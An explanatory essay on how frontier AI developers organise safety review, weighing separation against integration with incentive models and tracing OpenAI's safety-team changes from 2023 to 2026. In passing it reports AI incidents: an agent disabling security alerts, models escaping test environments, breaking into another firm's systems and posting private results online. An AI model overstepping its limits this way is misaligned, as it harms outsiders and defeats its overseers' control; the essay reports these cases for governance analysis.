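# Where AI developers place safety review, and how separate it is from product divisions

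## The decisions that safety review informs

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the most capable level of the day. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their newest models write and run software, search the internet and work through long tasks with little supervision, and some of those abilities could do serious damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers four dangers: large cyberattacks; help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; manipulation of the public; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. The company's definition of severe harm includes a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI published the framework on May 28, 2026, to explain how its practices line up with new laws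 in California and the European Union.

Safety review means testing a model and its safeguards, and judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A safeguard is any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a nerve agent. A developer makes several decisions about the same model, often months apart, and each one requires a judgement about risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, lists commitments on when to test as a shared element, such as testing during training, before deployment and after it.

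### One model, from training to withdrawal

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. An invented model called Harrier can serve as an example, going through the same three stages and a fourth for the time after customers have it.

Harrier starts as a training run on a very large number of chips. In the later part of training, called reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks repeatedly, and the training software adjusts it towards whatever earned a high score. Many of the tasks involve running code or using tools, so Harrier is already acting on real computers well before anyone outside the company hears of it. At this stage, the company decides whether to continue, change or pause the run.

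Much of the evidence is collected automatically. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company counts warnings of misbehaviour across the steps of an RL run and uses the trend when deciding whether to continue the run. ("Alignment" is the work of making a model behave as its developers intend.) Harrier's developer will also have set some capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger required safeguards. For example, if Harrier can break into well-defended systems without human help, a threshold might require it to run only on machines with no internet access. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

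Pausing a run is expensive because the chips and the researchers cost the same whether or not the model is improving. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold on August 18, the day of the post. The company estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint. These figures come from OpenAI, which has some interest in showing that it makes sacrifices for safety.

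The next decision concerns internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, often before any release. The developer decides who may use Harrier, for which tasks, and what the model may access. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the November post, reports that OpenAI staff give internal models access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, and that the risk rises with this access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as internally deployed if it does privileged tasks such as AI research, generating training data or testing other models, even when the public can also use it. By that definition, Harrier's internal deployment does not end when it goes on sale.

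Observing models during real work produces evidence that tests miss. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts, a failure few people would have written a test for. But OpenAI notes that such observation has limits, because monitors may overlook misbehaviour, rare failures may take a long time to appear, and researchers use models differently from other people. To find failures that ordinary use would not reveal, the company gives other AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for ways to make a model misbehave.

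Delaying internal deployment mostly slows the developer's own work. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of a fourfold average productivity gain among staff who used its Mythos Preview model, and a developer that keeps Harrier from its own engineers gives up whatever gain Harrier would have brought them. It also does so privately, as outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal deployment than about how they decide on releases, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The paper cites researchers who suspect that companies may largely lack procedures for internal deployment decisions.

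The release decision, whether to make a model available outside the company, draws on the most evidence. By this point Harrier has gone through standard tests, attempts by experts to make it misbehave (red-teaming), and perhaps trials by outside evaluators. None of these measures the model exactly. A model may do better later, with better tools or more skilful prompting, so OpenAI treats a one-time test of ability as a lower bound, and says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. Models can also recognise that they are being tested, but they don't necessarily behave better when they do. OpenAI found that the models that reasoned most about the test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests still ranked models usefully, but their scores were a poor guide to how often a model would misbehave in practice.

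The reviewers then have to judge residual risk, the risk that remains with safeguards in place. If Harrier's filters stop most dangerous biology questions, the residual risk lies in the ones that get through. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI deploys a model whose residual risk is above the acceptable level only if it adds safeguards that bring the risk down. At launch the developer usually publishes a system card, which reports how it tested the model and what it found. The cards for OpenAI's GPT‑6.2, for example, cover tests of whether agents get around explicit refusals of permission.

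Delay at this point reduces a developer's revenue and weakens its competitive position, and outsiders can see the pressure most easily here. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said in April 2025 it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. At about the same time, there were reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT‑4. Johannes Heidecke, then its preparedness chief, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder. Both could be true, since a quicker review is not always worse. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicted that the pauses of August 2026 would also mean longer waits between releases for businesses that build on the models.

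After release, the developer decides whether to leave Harrier as it is, restrict it, test it again or withdraw it. It has evidence from automatic detectors, human investigators, users' complaints and intelligence about criminal groups. For some dangers, this will always be the main evidence. OpenAI considers monitoring after release a better answer to many manipulation risks than testing beforehand, since an influence campaign only takes shape once people run one. The developer also decides at least every six months whether to update the risk report on its most capable models. Delay at this stage leaves a harmful product in use, whereas delay before release costs the developer money.

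### Why a check before release is not enough

For ordinary products, the last of those internal checks is the one that protects the public. A car that fails on the maker's test track hurts, at worst, the maker's staff. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler instead compared internal AI deployment to a test flight in which a new aircraft crashes into people on the ground.

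In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The day before, it had disclosed another episode, in which an unreleased model was told to keep its test results private but found a way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The publication Transformer calculated that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub episode at least ten weeks after it happened. OpenAI withdrew the model, though no law required it to, and restored it internally after improving the safeguards. An employee who posts under the name Roon thought it a good sign that the company would withdraw "a well loved system" even though this set back its own progress.

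Stronger containment helps prevent failures like these, but at OpenAI it did not remove the need for someone to judge, during a training run, whether the model was safe to keep training. ITHome reports that on September 20, after the company had spent weeks hardening its containment, a research model in training used a flaw in the configuration of the network's address system to get limited internet access, and that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

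Developers also face a slower danger because they now use existing models to build new ones. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models wrote over 80% of its code. Charnock and colleagues point out that a misaligned or compromised model doing this work could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in software or corrupt the data that trains its successor. If a model did any of these things, a later review of the next model would rely on damaged evidence. Nobody has shown this happening on a serious scale, but the possibility is a reason to review models earlier.

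The incidents also cannot be used to calculate a rate. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, 2026, included six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months, but the company chose which reports to include. A developer that publishes more incidents will also look worse than one that publishes none. Still, a few confirmed cases show that harm can reach outsiders before release, and a review that starts at the release decision is too late for those cases.

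By September 28 OpenAI itself had reached much the same position, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. The company's aspiration was for these to be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that pharmaceutical companies already have to send the American regulator detailed trial protocols before testing begins.

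### Who takes part, and what they are paid for

Six kinds of staff contribute to Harrier's progress. Researchers build the model, and companies tend to reward them for gains in ability. Product teams turn it into something people can use, and are judged by launch dates and user numbers. Sales staff sign contracts, often for commission. The security team protects the company's systems and the model's weights, the file of numbers a thief would need to copy the model, and it succeeds when there are no breaches. Lawyers try to keep the company within the law and out of court. Safety staff run the tests and write the assessments. Their work is the hardest to reward because they also succeed when nothing goes wrong, and it is hard to tell from outside whether they had good reason to delay a launch. These are generalisations, and any one developer may set its bonuses differently.

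People disagree about how much such incentives distort decisions. In a lawsuit filed against OpenAI in November 2026, California's attorney general alleged 80 incidents and an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

A decision right is the formal power to advise on, approve, block or reverse a decision. A safety team that can recommend delaying Harrier, but cannot stop the launch, has a right to advise and no right to block. A reporting line is the chain of managers who set a person's tasks, pay and promotion. If the vice-president for product decides the chief tester's bonus, the tester's reporting line runs through product, whatever her job title.

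### Four places for the reviewers

A developer can put its safety reviewers in one of four places, including product and research. Reviewers in product report to the executive who is trying to launch Harrier. They learn early what customers will do with it, but their manager's targets depend on the launch date. Reviewers in research work beside the people running the training and have easy access to the logs and expertise, but their manager wants the training run to continue.

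The company can instead create a separate review unit under the chief executive. The head of review then has the same rank as the heads of research and product, and disagreements about Harrier go to the chief executive, who is also responsible for revenue. Alternatively, the reviewers can report to the board of directors, which appoints and can overrule the chief executive. The reviewers' findings then reach the directors without passing through management first, but directors meet only occasionally and know the technology less well.

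Companies mix these in practice. In April 2025 OpenAI described its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders, who judge whether safeguards are sufficient and may recommend approval, further tests or stronger protection. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees it. Three different groups therefore handle advice, decisions and oversight, and the staff who do the testing may belong to a fourth. Where those staff belong can also be disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

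The best place for safety review may also depend on the stage of development, because a release can wait for a committee to meet but a training run often can't. Under monitoring rules OpenAI described in August 2026, a top-priority alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. No board could make that decision in time, so whoever is on duty needs the authority to stop the run and a manager who will not penalize them for using it.

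## What separation means, and the arguments for and against it

An engineer with the authority to stop a training run may still depend on the head of research for her next bonus, which gives her a reason not to stop the run. Companies often combine formal authority with this kind of dependence, so it helps to ask which parts of a reviewer's working life the product and research managers control.

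### The parts of separation

Seven things can vary more or less independently: the reporting line, the decision right, appointment and removal, pay, budget and computing power, access to information, and timing.

A reporting line normally combines several of these, but a company can separate them. At Harrier's developer, the head of research could assign the reviewers' daily tasks while a board committee appointed and dismissed their chief and the personnel department set their pay on a fixed scale. Protection from dismissal matters most when a reviewer has bad news to deliver. Pay has a steadier influence, and it includes more than salary. A reviewer who reports to the board but owns a large block of company shares still gains from a successful launch.

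Thorough testing requires many chips, and the researchers want the same chips for training. If the head of research allocates the chips week by week, he can cut a test short without telling anyone to be lenient with Harrier. A guaranteed share of the company's computing power would prevent that, even if the reviewers stayed in his division.

Access to information also comes in degrees. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four kinds of information: structural information, such as organisation charts and safety policies; internal reports; incident records and staff interviews; and technical material, such as logs and code. Someone who sees only the policies can confirm that Harrier's developer has a release procedure, but not that anyone followed it. Technical access gives better evidence but also increases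 the risk of a leak. In-house auditors reduce that risk, but their independence is easier to doubt.

Separation can lose its value if review starts too late. Even a fully independent reviewer who first sees Harrier two days before launch can do little except agree or ask for a delay.

The decision right determines what happens after a reviewer reaches a judgement, whereas the other six protect that judgement from interference. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) uses bank supervision as an example. It describes a supervisor who doesn't depend on the bank for money, can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and can finally freeze a product or block a dividend. The paper argues that the evaluators Anthropic plans to bring inside the company will have an employee's access, but neither independent funding nor the power to halt anything.

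### Hard cases

Safety review is separate from a product division to the extent that the division's managers cannot influence what the reviewers look at or what they report. Separation is distinct from the power to stop the division's work, and a company can give reviewers either one without the other.

Suppose Harrier's reviewers report to the board and have their own budget and full access to the logs, but no veto. By this definition they are separate, since nobody in product or research can interfere with their judgement, but the chief executive can still launch over their objections. The value of their separation depends on how hard it is for him to ignore their report, and ignoring it is harder if the board automatically receives it or the company has to publish it.

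OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group partly fits this description. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of 12 developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave OpenAI 90% for having an advisory committee but only 50% for the committee's ability to challenge management, noting that the leadership can make decisions without the group. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do better or worse in practice.

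The reverse case is a tester who works inside the product division and has a veto, but the head of product decides her bonus. She formally has more power than the board's reviewers, but she may never use her veto if doing so would lose her a promotion. Her record would then look the same as if every model had been safe.

An embedded team whose head only the board can remove is harder to classify. The team sits in the research division, so it sees problems early and knows the people running the training. The head of research can't dismiss the team's leader for an unwelcome report, but he may still control the team's chips, set its staff's pay and move its best tester to another project. This team is partly separate. The company could make it mostly separate, while keeping it in the research division, by giving it a fixed budget and a pay scale outside his control. It would probably do better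 work than a fully separate team that had to request every log in writing.

Separating reviewers from product divisions isn't enough if they also make the decisions they review. The Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed in 2025 made the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for approving relevant training and deployment decisions and for overseeing the policy itself. In the three lines model, operating units own their risks, a second function challenges them, and internal audit checks both. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer belonged to the first line or the second. If an officer approves Harrier's release and the board later asks her whether the approval was sound, she is reviewing her own work.

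### Why reviewers might lean towards speed

The argument for separation has four premises. First, product and research managers benefit from moving quickly. Second, reviewers who work for those managers face the same pressure to move quickly. Third, a separate reporting line reduces that pressure. Fourth, separate reviewers report more frankly but have less technical knowledge, and the company gains more from the frankness than it loses from the reduced knowledge.

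Managers are rewarded for launches, but they can also lose from moving too fast. If Harrier helped someone carry out a large cyberattack, the head of product might lose her job and much of the value of her shares, so she already has some reason to want an honest review. But the reward for a launch is likely and comes soon, while an accident is unlikely and much of the damage would fall on strangers. A manager who ignored a 1-in-200 risk of disaster at every launch would have about a 95% chance of getting through ten launches without a disaster. If she did, she would have an excellent record and might think less of the people who had urged caution.

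It is less clear that her reviewers would share her outlook. Many safety researchers chose the work because they worry about the risks, and the good ones can quickly find another job. But if conscientious people leave, their replacements may be more accommodating. The pressure can also affect how people spend their time, even if no one hides a result, and economists have a model of this.

### Paying for the task that can be measured

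*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies employees with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. In one example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may focus on teaching the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and good writing, which the employer also wants.

Harrier's testers could face the same choice. Let t₁ be the effort an employee puts into preparing launches and t₂ the effort she puts into looking for hidden dangers. The company gains B(t₁, t₂) from her work, and the work costs her C(t₁, t₂) in time and fatigue. It can measure launch work, with some random error, but it can't measure the search for dangers at all. Her pay is

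wage = αx + β

where x is measured launch performance, β is a fixed salary and α is the bonus rate. If she puts some effort into both tasks, the best bonus rate for the company is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the company's gains from a little more effort on each task. The terms with two subscripts describe how the employee's cost of effort rises as she does more of either task. C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much safety work an extra hour of launch work displaces. The denominator reduces the bonus when measurement is noisy (σ² is the variance of the error) and the employee dislikes risk (r), since otherwise her income would depend too much on luck.

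The upper half matters more here. It is the value of the extra launch work minus the value of the safety work that the bonus displaces. Suppose an extra hour of either task is worth $1,000 to the company, and the company can measure launch work perfectly, so the lower half equals one. If the tasks don't compete, the best bonus is the full $1,000 an hour. If each extra hour of launch work displaces 48 minutes of safety work, the best bonus falls to $200 an hour, even though launch work is as valuable and as easy to measure as before.

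If the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured task, and the employee can move her effort freely between tasks, the best contract has no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work willingly, so employees on a flat salary still make some effort.

A company that wants fast launches may not like that advice, but it has an alternative under the model. With two employees, the best design gives one the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other the tasks that are easiest. The company can then pay the launch manager generously for launches without tempting the reviewer, who doesn't work on them. A related result favours restricting people's other activities when their main work is hard to measure. For Harrier's developer, this would mean not lending reviewers to the launch team in a busy week.

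This is good support for giving safety testers a job of their own, but only partial support for putting them in a separate department. The model applies to any tester with a flat salary and no launch duties, whichever department she works in. Inside the research division, though, she has no protection from a manager who decides what she tests and whose own bonus depends on the schedule. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assumed that there is no advantage in having the same person do two related tasks. A tester who understands Harrier better because she helped to train it has that advantage, so their model can't be used to determine whether separating her from the training is worthwhile.

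### What a separate line changes

If the reviewers report to the chief executive instead, their boss is still responsible for revenue and may want the launch as much as the head of product does. Reporting to the board does not guarantee independence either. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues for a unit that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, but still lists capture by senior management among its limitations. Whoever they report to, reviewers also have friends in research, and perhaps shares in the company.

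A separate reporting line does, however, change who has to take part in suppressing a warning. If Harrier's tester works for the head of research, they can settle a disagreement without anyone else hearing of it. If she works for someone else, he has to persuade her chief or take the matter to someone more senior, and whoever overrules her has to know what she found. A chief executive who is determined to launch can still do so, but separation makes it harder for him to claim afterwards that he wasn't told about the warning.

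Separation may also improve the model before it reaches the reviewers. *The Perils of Friendly Oversight* (Gerardi, Grillo and Monzón, 2022) analyses a setting in which a proposer can work to improve a proposal and an expert with preferences of her own evaluates it. An expert who favours the proposal can reduce its chance of approval when it is easy to motivate the proposer to work and the alternative to approval isn't too attractive. A product team that expects a friendly review has less reason to fix Harrier's faults beforehand, so a head of product who wants more launches might do well to ask for a stricter reviewer. The result is theoretical, and real product managers may not reason this way.

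### Opposed advocates

So far the reviewers have been neutral. Dewatripont and Tirole argue in *Advocates* (1999) that a decision maker can often get better information from two people with opposite goals, like the lawyers in a trial. Beniers, Dur and Swank restate the model in *Sequential Advocacy* (2003) in a compact form that is easy to apply to Harrier.

Suppose the company has given Harrier to a limited group of customers. It can now widen the release, withdraw the model or leave things as they are. There may be a good reason to widen, a good reason to withdraw, both or neither. If the investigators find only one of these reasons, the company acts on it; otherwise it changes nothing. Searching for either reason takes effort K and succeeds with probability x. The company can't verify how hard anyone searched and can't base a contract on the evidence itself, so it has to pay the investigators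 according to the final decision.

An advocate for withdrawal gets a bonus, w, only if the company withdraws Harrier. This happens if she finds her evidence, with probability x, and her opponent fails to find his, with probability 1 − x. The smallest bonus that makes her effort worthwhile satisfies x(1 − x)w = K, so

w = K / [x(1 − x)]

With K = 1 and x = 0.3, the bonus is about 4.8. She collects it 21% of the time, so she earns 1 on average, which just covers her effort. Her opponent's contract mirrors hers, so the company pays an average of 2 for both searches.

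Now give both searches to one neutral investigator and pay her a bonus if the decision changes in either direction. If she finds evidence on both sides, the two pieces cancel out and she earns nothing, just as if she had found nothing. Her second search can therefore cost her the reward from the first. Searching one side earns the bonus with probability x and searching both sides earns it with probability 2x(1 − x), a difference of x(1 − 2x). To make her do both, the company has to offer at least

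w = K / [x(1 − 2x)]

With the same numbers, the bonus is about 8.3. The company pays 3.5 on average for evidence that two advocates would have supplied for 2. If x is one half or more, no bonus of this kind will make her search both sides.

The model supports opposition, which goes further than separation. A neutral review unit under the chief executive is more like the single investigator than either advocate. The advocates in the restated model also cannot forge or conceal evidence, so the model does not cover a reviewer who finds a danger and keeps quiet about it, which is a large part of the worry about reviewers inside research.

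Using advocates also fits poorly with Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to pay a flat salary for work that is hard to measure, because an advocate needs a bonus that depends on the decision. A flat salary seems less risky for safety reviewers. Evidence about an AI model is often ambiguous, and someone who earned money whenever a launch was blocked would have a reason to read every odd result as a danger. A company can keep some of the benefit of advocacy by assigning the roles without the bonuses. One team could write the case for releasing Harrier, another could try to break it, and both could earn promotion for careful work.

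Later theory partly supports the preference for partisans. *Partisan Advocates* finds that they cost less to hire than impartial agents, and extends the analysis to contracts that can reward the information itself. *Brave New Data* (2026) finds that the best contract pays equally for evidence on either side when evidence is cheap to acquire, but for one side only as evidence becomes more expensive. For Harrier, this might mean asking the same people to look for both good and bad news in cheap automated tests, and reserving an adversarial brief for months of expert red-teaming.

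*Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2021) describes work by Che and Kartik (2009) in which an adviser may investigate more when she disagrees more with the person she advises. It also describes a model by Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) in which each extra adviser relies on the others to do the searching, so a single biased expert may be better than several. If a developer brings in three outside evaluators, its own team may therefore work less hard than before.

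It also matters whether the advocates search at the same time or in turn. Beniers and colleagues divided the time for research into two periods and found that when both advocates search at once, early evidence for one side discourages the other from continuing. The company then has to pay them more than their effort costs to keep both working. If they take turns, the company can set the second advocate's reward based on what the first one found, which removes the overpayment but takes longer or yields less evidence. A release can usually wait for the product team to make its case and the reviewers to answer it, but taking turns is too slow for a training run that someone may have to pause within half an hour.

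### The case for integration

When OpenAI merged its safety and research teams in July 2026, research chief Mark Chen said he wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions", according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again. Its head of safety is leaving*. In a memo to staff obtained by WIRED, he wrote that the company was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, and that coordinating safety had become harder than ever. This is a serious argument, even though OpenAI had reasons to present the merger favourably.

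Many of the choices that make a model dangerous or safe come long before formal review. A tester who sits with the people training Harrier can object to a badly designed training task on the day they propose it, when changing it takes an afternoon. A separate reviewer may learn of the task only three months later, from its effects, when the options are an expensive retraining or a filter that hides the problem. Records do not show the tester's success, because nobody counts the dangerous models a company never trained. Any comparison based on how many launches reviewers stopped will therefore undervalue integration.

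The people who trained a model also know things about it that don't appear in a report. They remember that a score jumped after a particular change, or that a test gave odd results on the previous model, and they mention it to the colleagues they work beside. Separate reviewers mostly see what others think to send them, and their knowledge goes out of date quickly. Gomez and colleagues judge that assurance from audits of a model itself decays fast, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards, and that such audits need scarce specialists. Audits of governance, such as who can approve a release, stay valid longer and need less technical skill. So a developer loses less knowledge by separating the people who check its procedures than by separating those who test its models.

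Separate teams can also be easy to ignore. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that a central function can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them, and that many security organisations have moved specialists into engineering teams for that reason. A researcher is more likely to believe a colleague who has helped her fix bugs than a department she rarely hears from. Researchers who have a safety department may also treat safety as that department's job. The three lines model is meant to avoid this by leaving the operating unit responsible for its own risks.

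Critics reply that a team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product. TNW adds that outsiders could hold a named team to account for a decision more easily than if the work were spread across the company. An early role in decisions also doesn't protect a tester's independence. A tester who objects to a training task on the first day still has to give way if the head of research disagrees and controls her career.

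But this reply concerns pay, removal and the right to appeal, while the best arguments for integration concern access and timing. A company can seat testers with the researchers and let someone else decide their bonuses. It could also keep a small separate group to hear appeals and repeat the most important tests. It still can't get all the benefits of both integration and separation, because the testers who know Harrier best will have spent months working alongside its makers, and they may find it hardest to say that the work has gone wrong.

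### Detection against reporting

Whether franker reports are worth the loss of knowledge depends on how much franker the reports become and how much knowledge the company loses. The following example illustrates this tradeoff with invented numbers.

A hypothetical developer reviews 1,000 models, of which 10% are unsafe. Reviewers inside the research division detect 80% of the unsafe ones, because they know the technology well, but report only 60% of those they detect. Separate reviewers detect 65% and report 95% of those. The company fixes or stops every unsafe model that its reviewers report.

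| | Integrated reviewers | Separate reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models | 100 | 100 |
| Detected | 80 | 65 |
| Reported | 48 | about 62 |
| Unsafe models that pass | 52 | about 38 |
| Share of all models reviewed | 5.2% | 3.8% |

If u is the share of models that are unsafe, d the detection rate and r the reporting rate, the share of models that are unsafe and pass review is u(1 − dr). Separation lets fewer unsafe models through here, even though separate reviewers miss more, because integrated reviewers leave so much of what they find unreported. This advantage disappears if the separate reviewers' detection rate falls below about 51%, since they report 95% of what they detect, and 95% of 51% is roughly the 48% that integrated reviewers catch and report. It also disappears if integrated reviewers raise their reporting rate to about 77%, perhaps because the board protects their jobs.

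The result can reverse in favor of integration if integrated reviewers influence models earlier. Suppose they object to bad ideas during training and so reduce the share of unsafe models from 10% to 7%. If they still stay silent as often as before, 3.6% of all models are unsafe and pass, slightly less than the 3.8% under separation.

Separation can also lose its advantage if management doesn't listen to the separate unit. If the chief executive acts on every warning from integrated reviewers but on only three in four from the separate unit, the unit's 62 reports lead him to stop about 46 unsafe models, compared with 48 for the integrated reviewers.

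The table also leaves out false alarms. Suppose separate reviewers wrongly delay 10% of the 900 safe models because they know the models less well, while integrated reviewers delay 5%. Separation then causes 45 more delays and prevents about 14 more unsafe releases, or roughly three delays for each unsafe release prevented. That is a small burden if the danger is a biological weapon, but a large one if the company could have fixed the fault the following week.

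## How OpenAI moved its safety teams, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's repeated moves of its safety staff illustrate these tradeoffs. In 2023 it had three specialised safety teams. By August 2026 it had dissolved one, denied disbanding another, and placed its safety staff under an executive also responsible for research.

### Three teams in 2023

OpenAI divided its safety work largely by how far ahead each team looked. Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* (2026) describes three teams as of December 2023. Safety Systems worked to prevent misuse of existing models and products, while Superalignment developed safety standards for future models far more intelligent than people. Preparedness assessed whether OpenAI's newest models could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or by acting on their own.

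Superalignment was part of research. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was then chief scientist, led it with the safety researcher Jan Leike, and OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Preparedness's work was closer to safety review than Superalignment's, because it measured dangerous abilities and worked out how to contain them. Aleksander Mądry, a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led Preparedness, and Lilian Weng ran Safety Systems. Public accounts give less detail about which executives Mądry and Weng reported to than about what the three teams did.

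This design lets people work on problems that are years away without dropping them whenever a launch approaches. The drawback was that OpenAI's chief scientist worked on the safety of future models, while other people assessed the ones the company was about to sell.

### The closures of 2024

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved Superalignment. Leike publicly complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). He had also been disagreeing with the company's leadership, according to Fortune (2025).

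Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, cites reporting by Fortune that OpenAI's Superalignment team never got the computing power the company had promised. If so, OpenAI weakened the team without changing whom it reported to, even though the team had a very senior leader and, on paper, a protected budget.

In July 2024 OpenAI moved Mądry, the first head of Preparedness, to research on AI reasoning without announcing it, and put Joaquin Quiñonero Candela in charge of the team. An anonymous former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any power. That is one person's opinion, and OpenAI still employed Weng and John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, though Schulman left in August and Weng in November.

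The AGI Readiness team closed in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned and his staff moved to other departments. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. One reason he gave for leaving was the limits on what he could publish.

Both teams closed around the time their leaders left, so it is hard to say which caused which. A leader may resign because she sees the company losing interest in her team. Or she may resign for another reason, and the company may then decide the team isn't worth keeping without her. Either way, the two teams depended heavily on particular people. If OpenAI had considered their work a permanent function, it would naturally have replaced a leader who resigned.

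### Preparedness without a head

In April 2025 Candela announced that he had stopped managing Preparedness three weeks earlier to become an intern on a team applying AI to healthcare. A spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work, and that OpenAI had put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. The group's leaders would serve one-year terms, which the company said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives.

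This moved judgements about safeguards from the head of a team to the chair of a committee. A rotating chair has less time to grow too close to the researchers she reviews, but also to learn where they tend to cut corners. Outsiders had trouble judging how well the arrangement worked because the framework OpenAI published that day didn't name the committee's members. Even a former employee told Obsolete that they could never really tell what safety promises the company had made, or who was keeping them.

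In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment, which The Next Web calls the successor to Superalignment, after 16 months, and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist. But it also hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness, refilling a post that had apparently been vacant for much of the previous year.

### The merger with research

The largest change became public on July 10, 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had succeeded Weng as head of Safety Systems in 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head while the company looked for a permanent one.

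Jain therefore reports to Glaese, who presumably reports to Chen, who announced the change. It is less clear who Heidecke reported to, so it is uncertain how big a change this was. According to The Next Web, it was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

Chen justified the merger by saying that safety staff should take part in decisions earlier, and critics replied that those staff would find it harder to block a product. The two sides were partly talking about different divisions. The merger moved Jain's staff closer to the people who train models but did not put them under the executives who sell the models. At least on the organisation chart, a product manager who wants a lenient review still has no authority over the reviewers' careers.

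The position is weaker when the disagreement is with research. If Jain wants to stop a training run and the researchers want to continue, Glaese is responsible for both sides and can settle the matter before the chief executive hears about it.

### Whether OpenAI disbanded Preparedness

In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and handed its subjects, such as biological and cyber risk, to senior staff in existing teams. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". OpenAI gave ETV Bharat the same statement, word for word (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW updated its article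 on August 18.

In both accounts, different senior people are responsible for different dangers, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. They all report to Jain, but that doesn't show they are a team, because Jain manages the other safety staff too. In the spring, Preparedness also had its own head, Scandinaro, who could compare the biology results with the cyber results and give one opinion on a model. He stayed at OpenAI but moved to studying the implications of AI systems that improve themselves, and the company's statement named no successor.

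"Disbanded" is too strong if the same people still run the same tests, but the denial omits the loss of a dedicated head. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that several teams shared the preparedness work. Scandinaro may have spent about five months rebuilding a single team that the company then split up again, or he may only have coordinated people who worked elsewhere all along, in which case much less changed in July than the headlines suggested.

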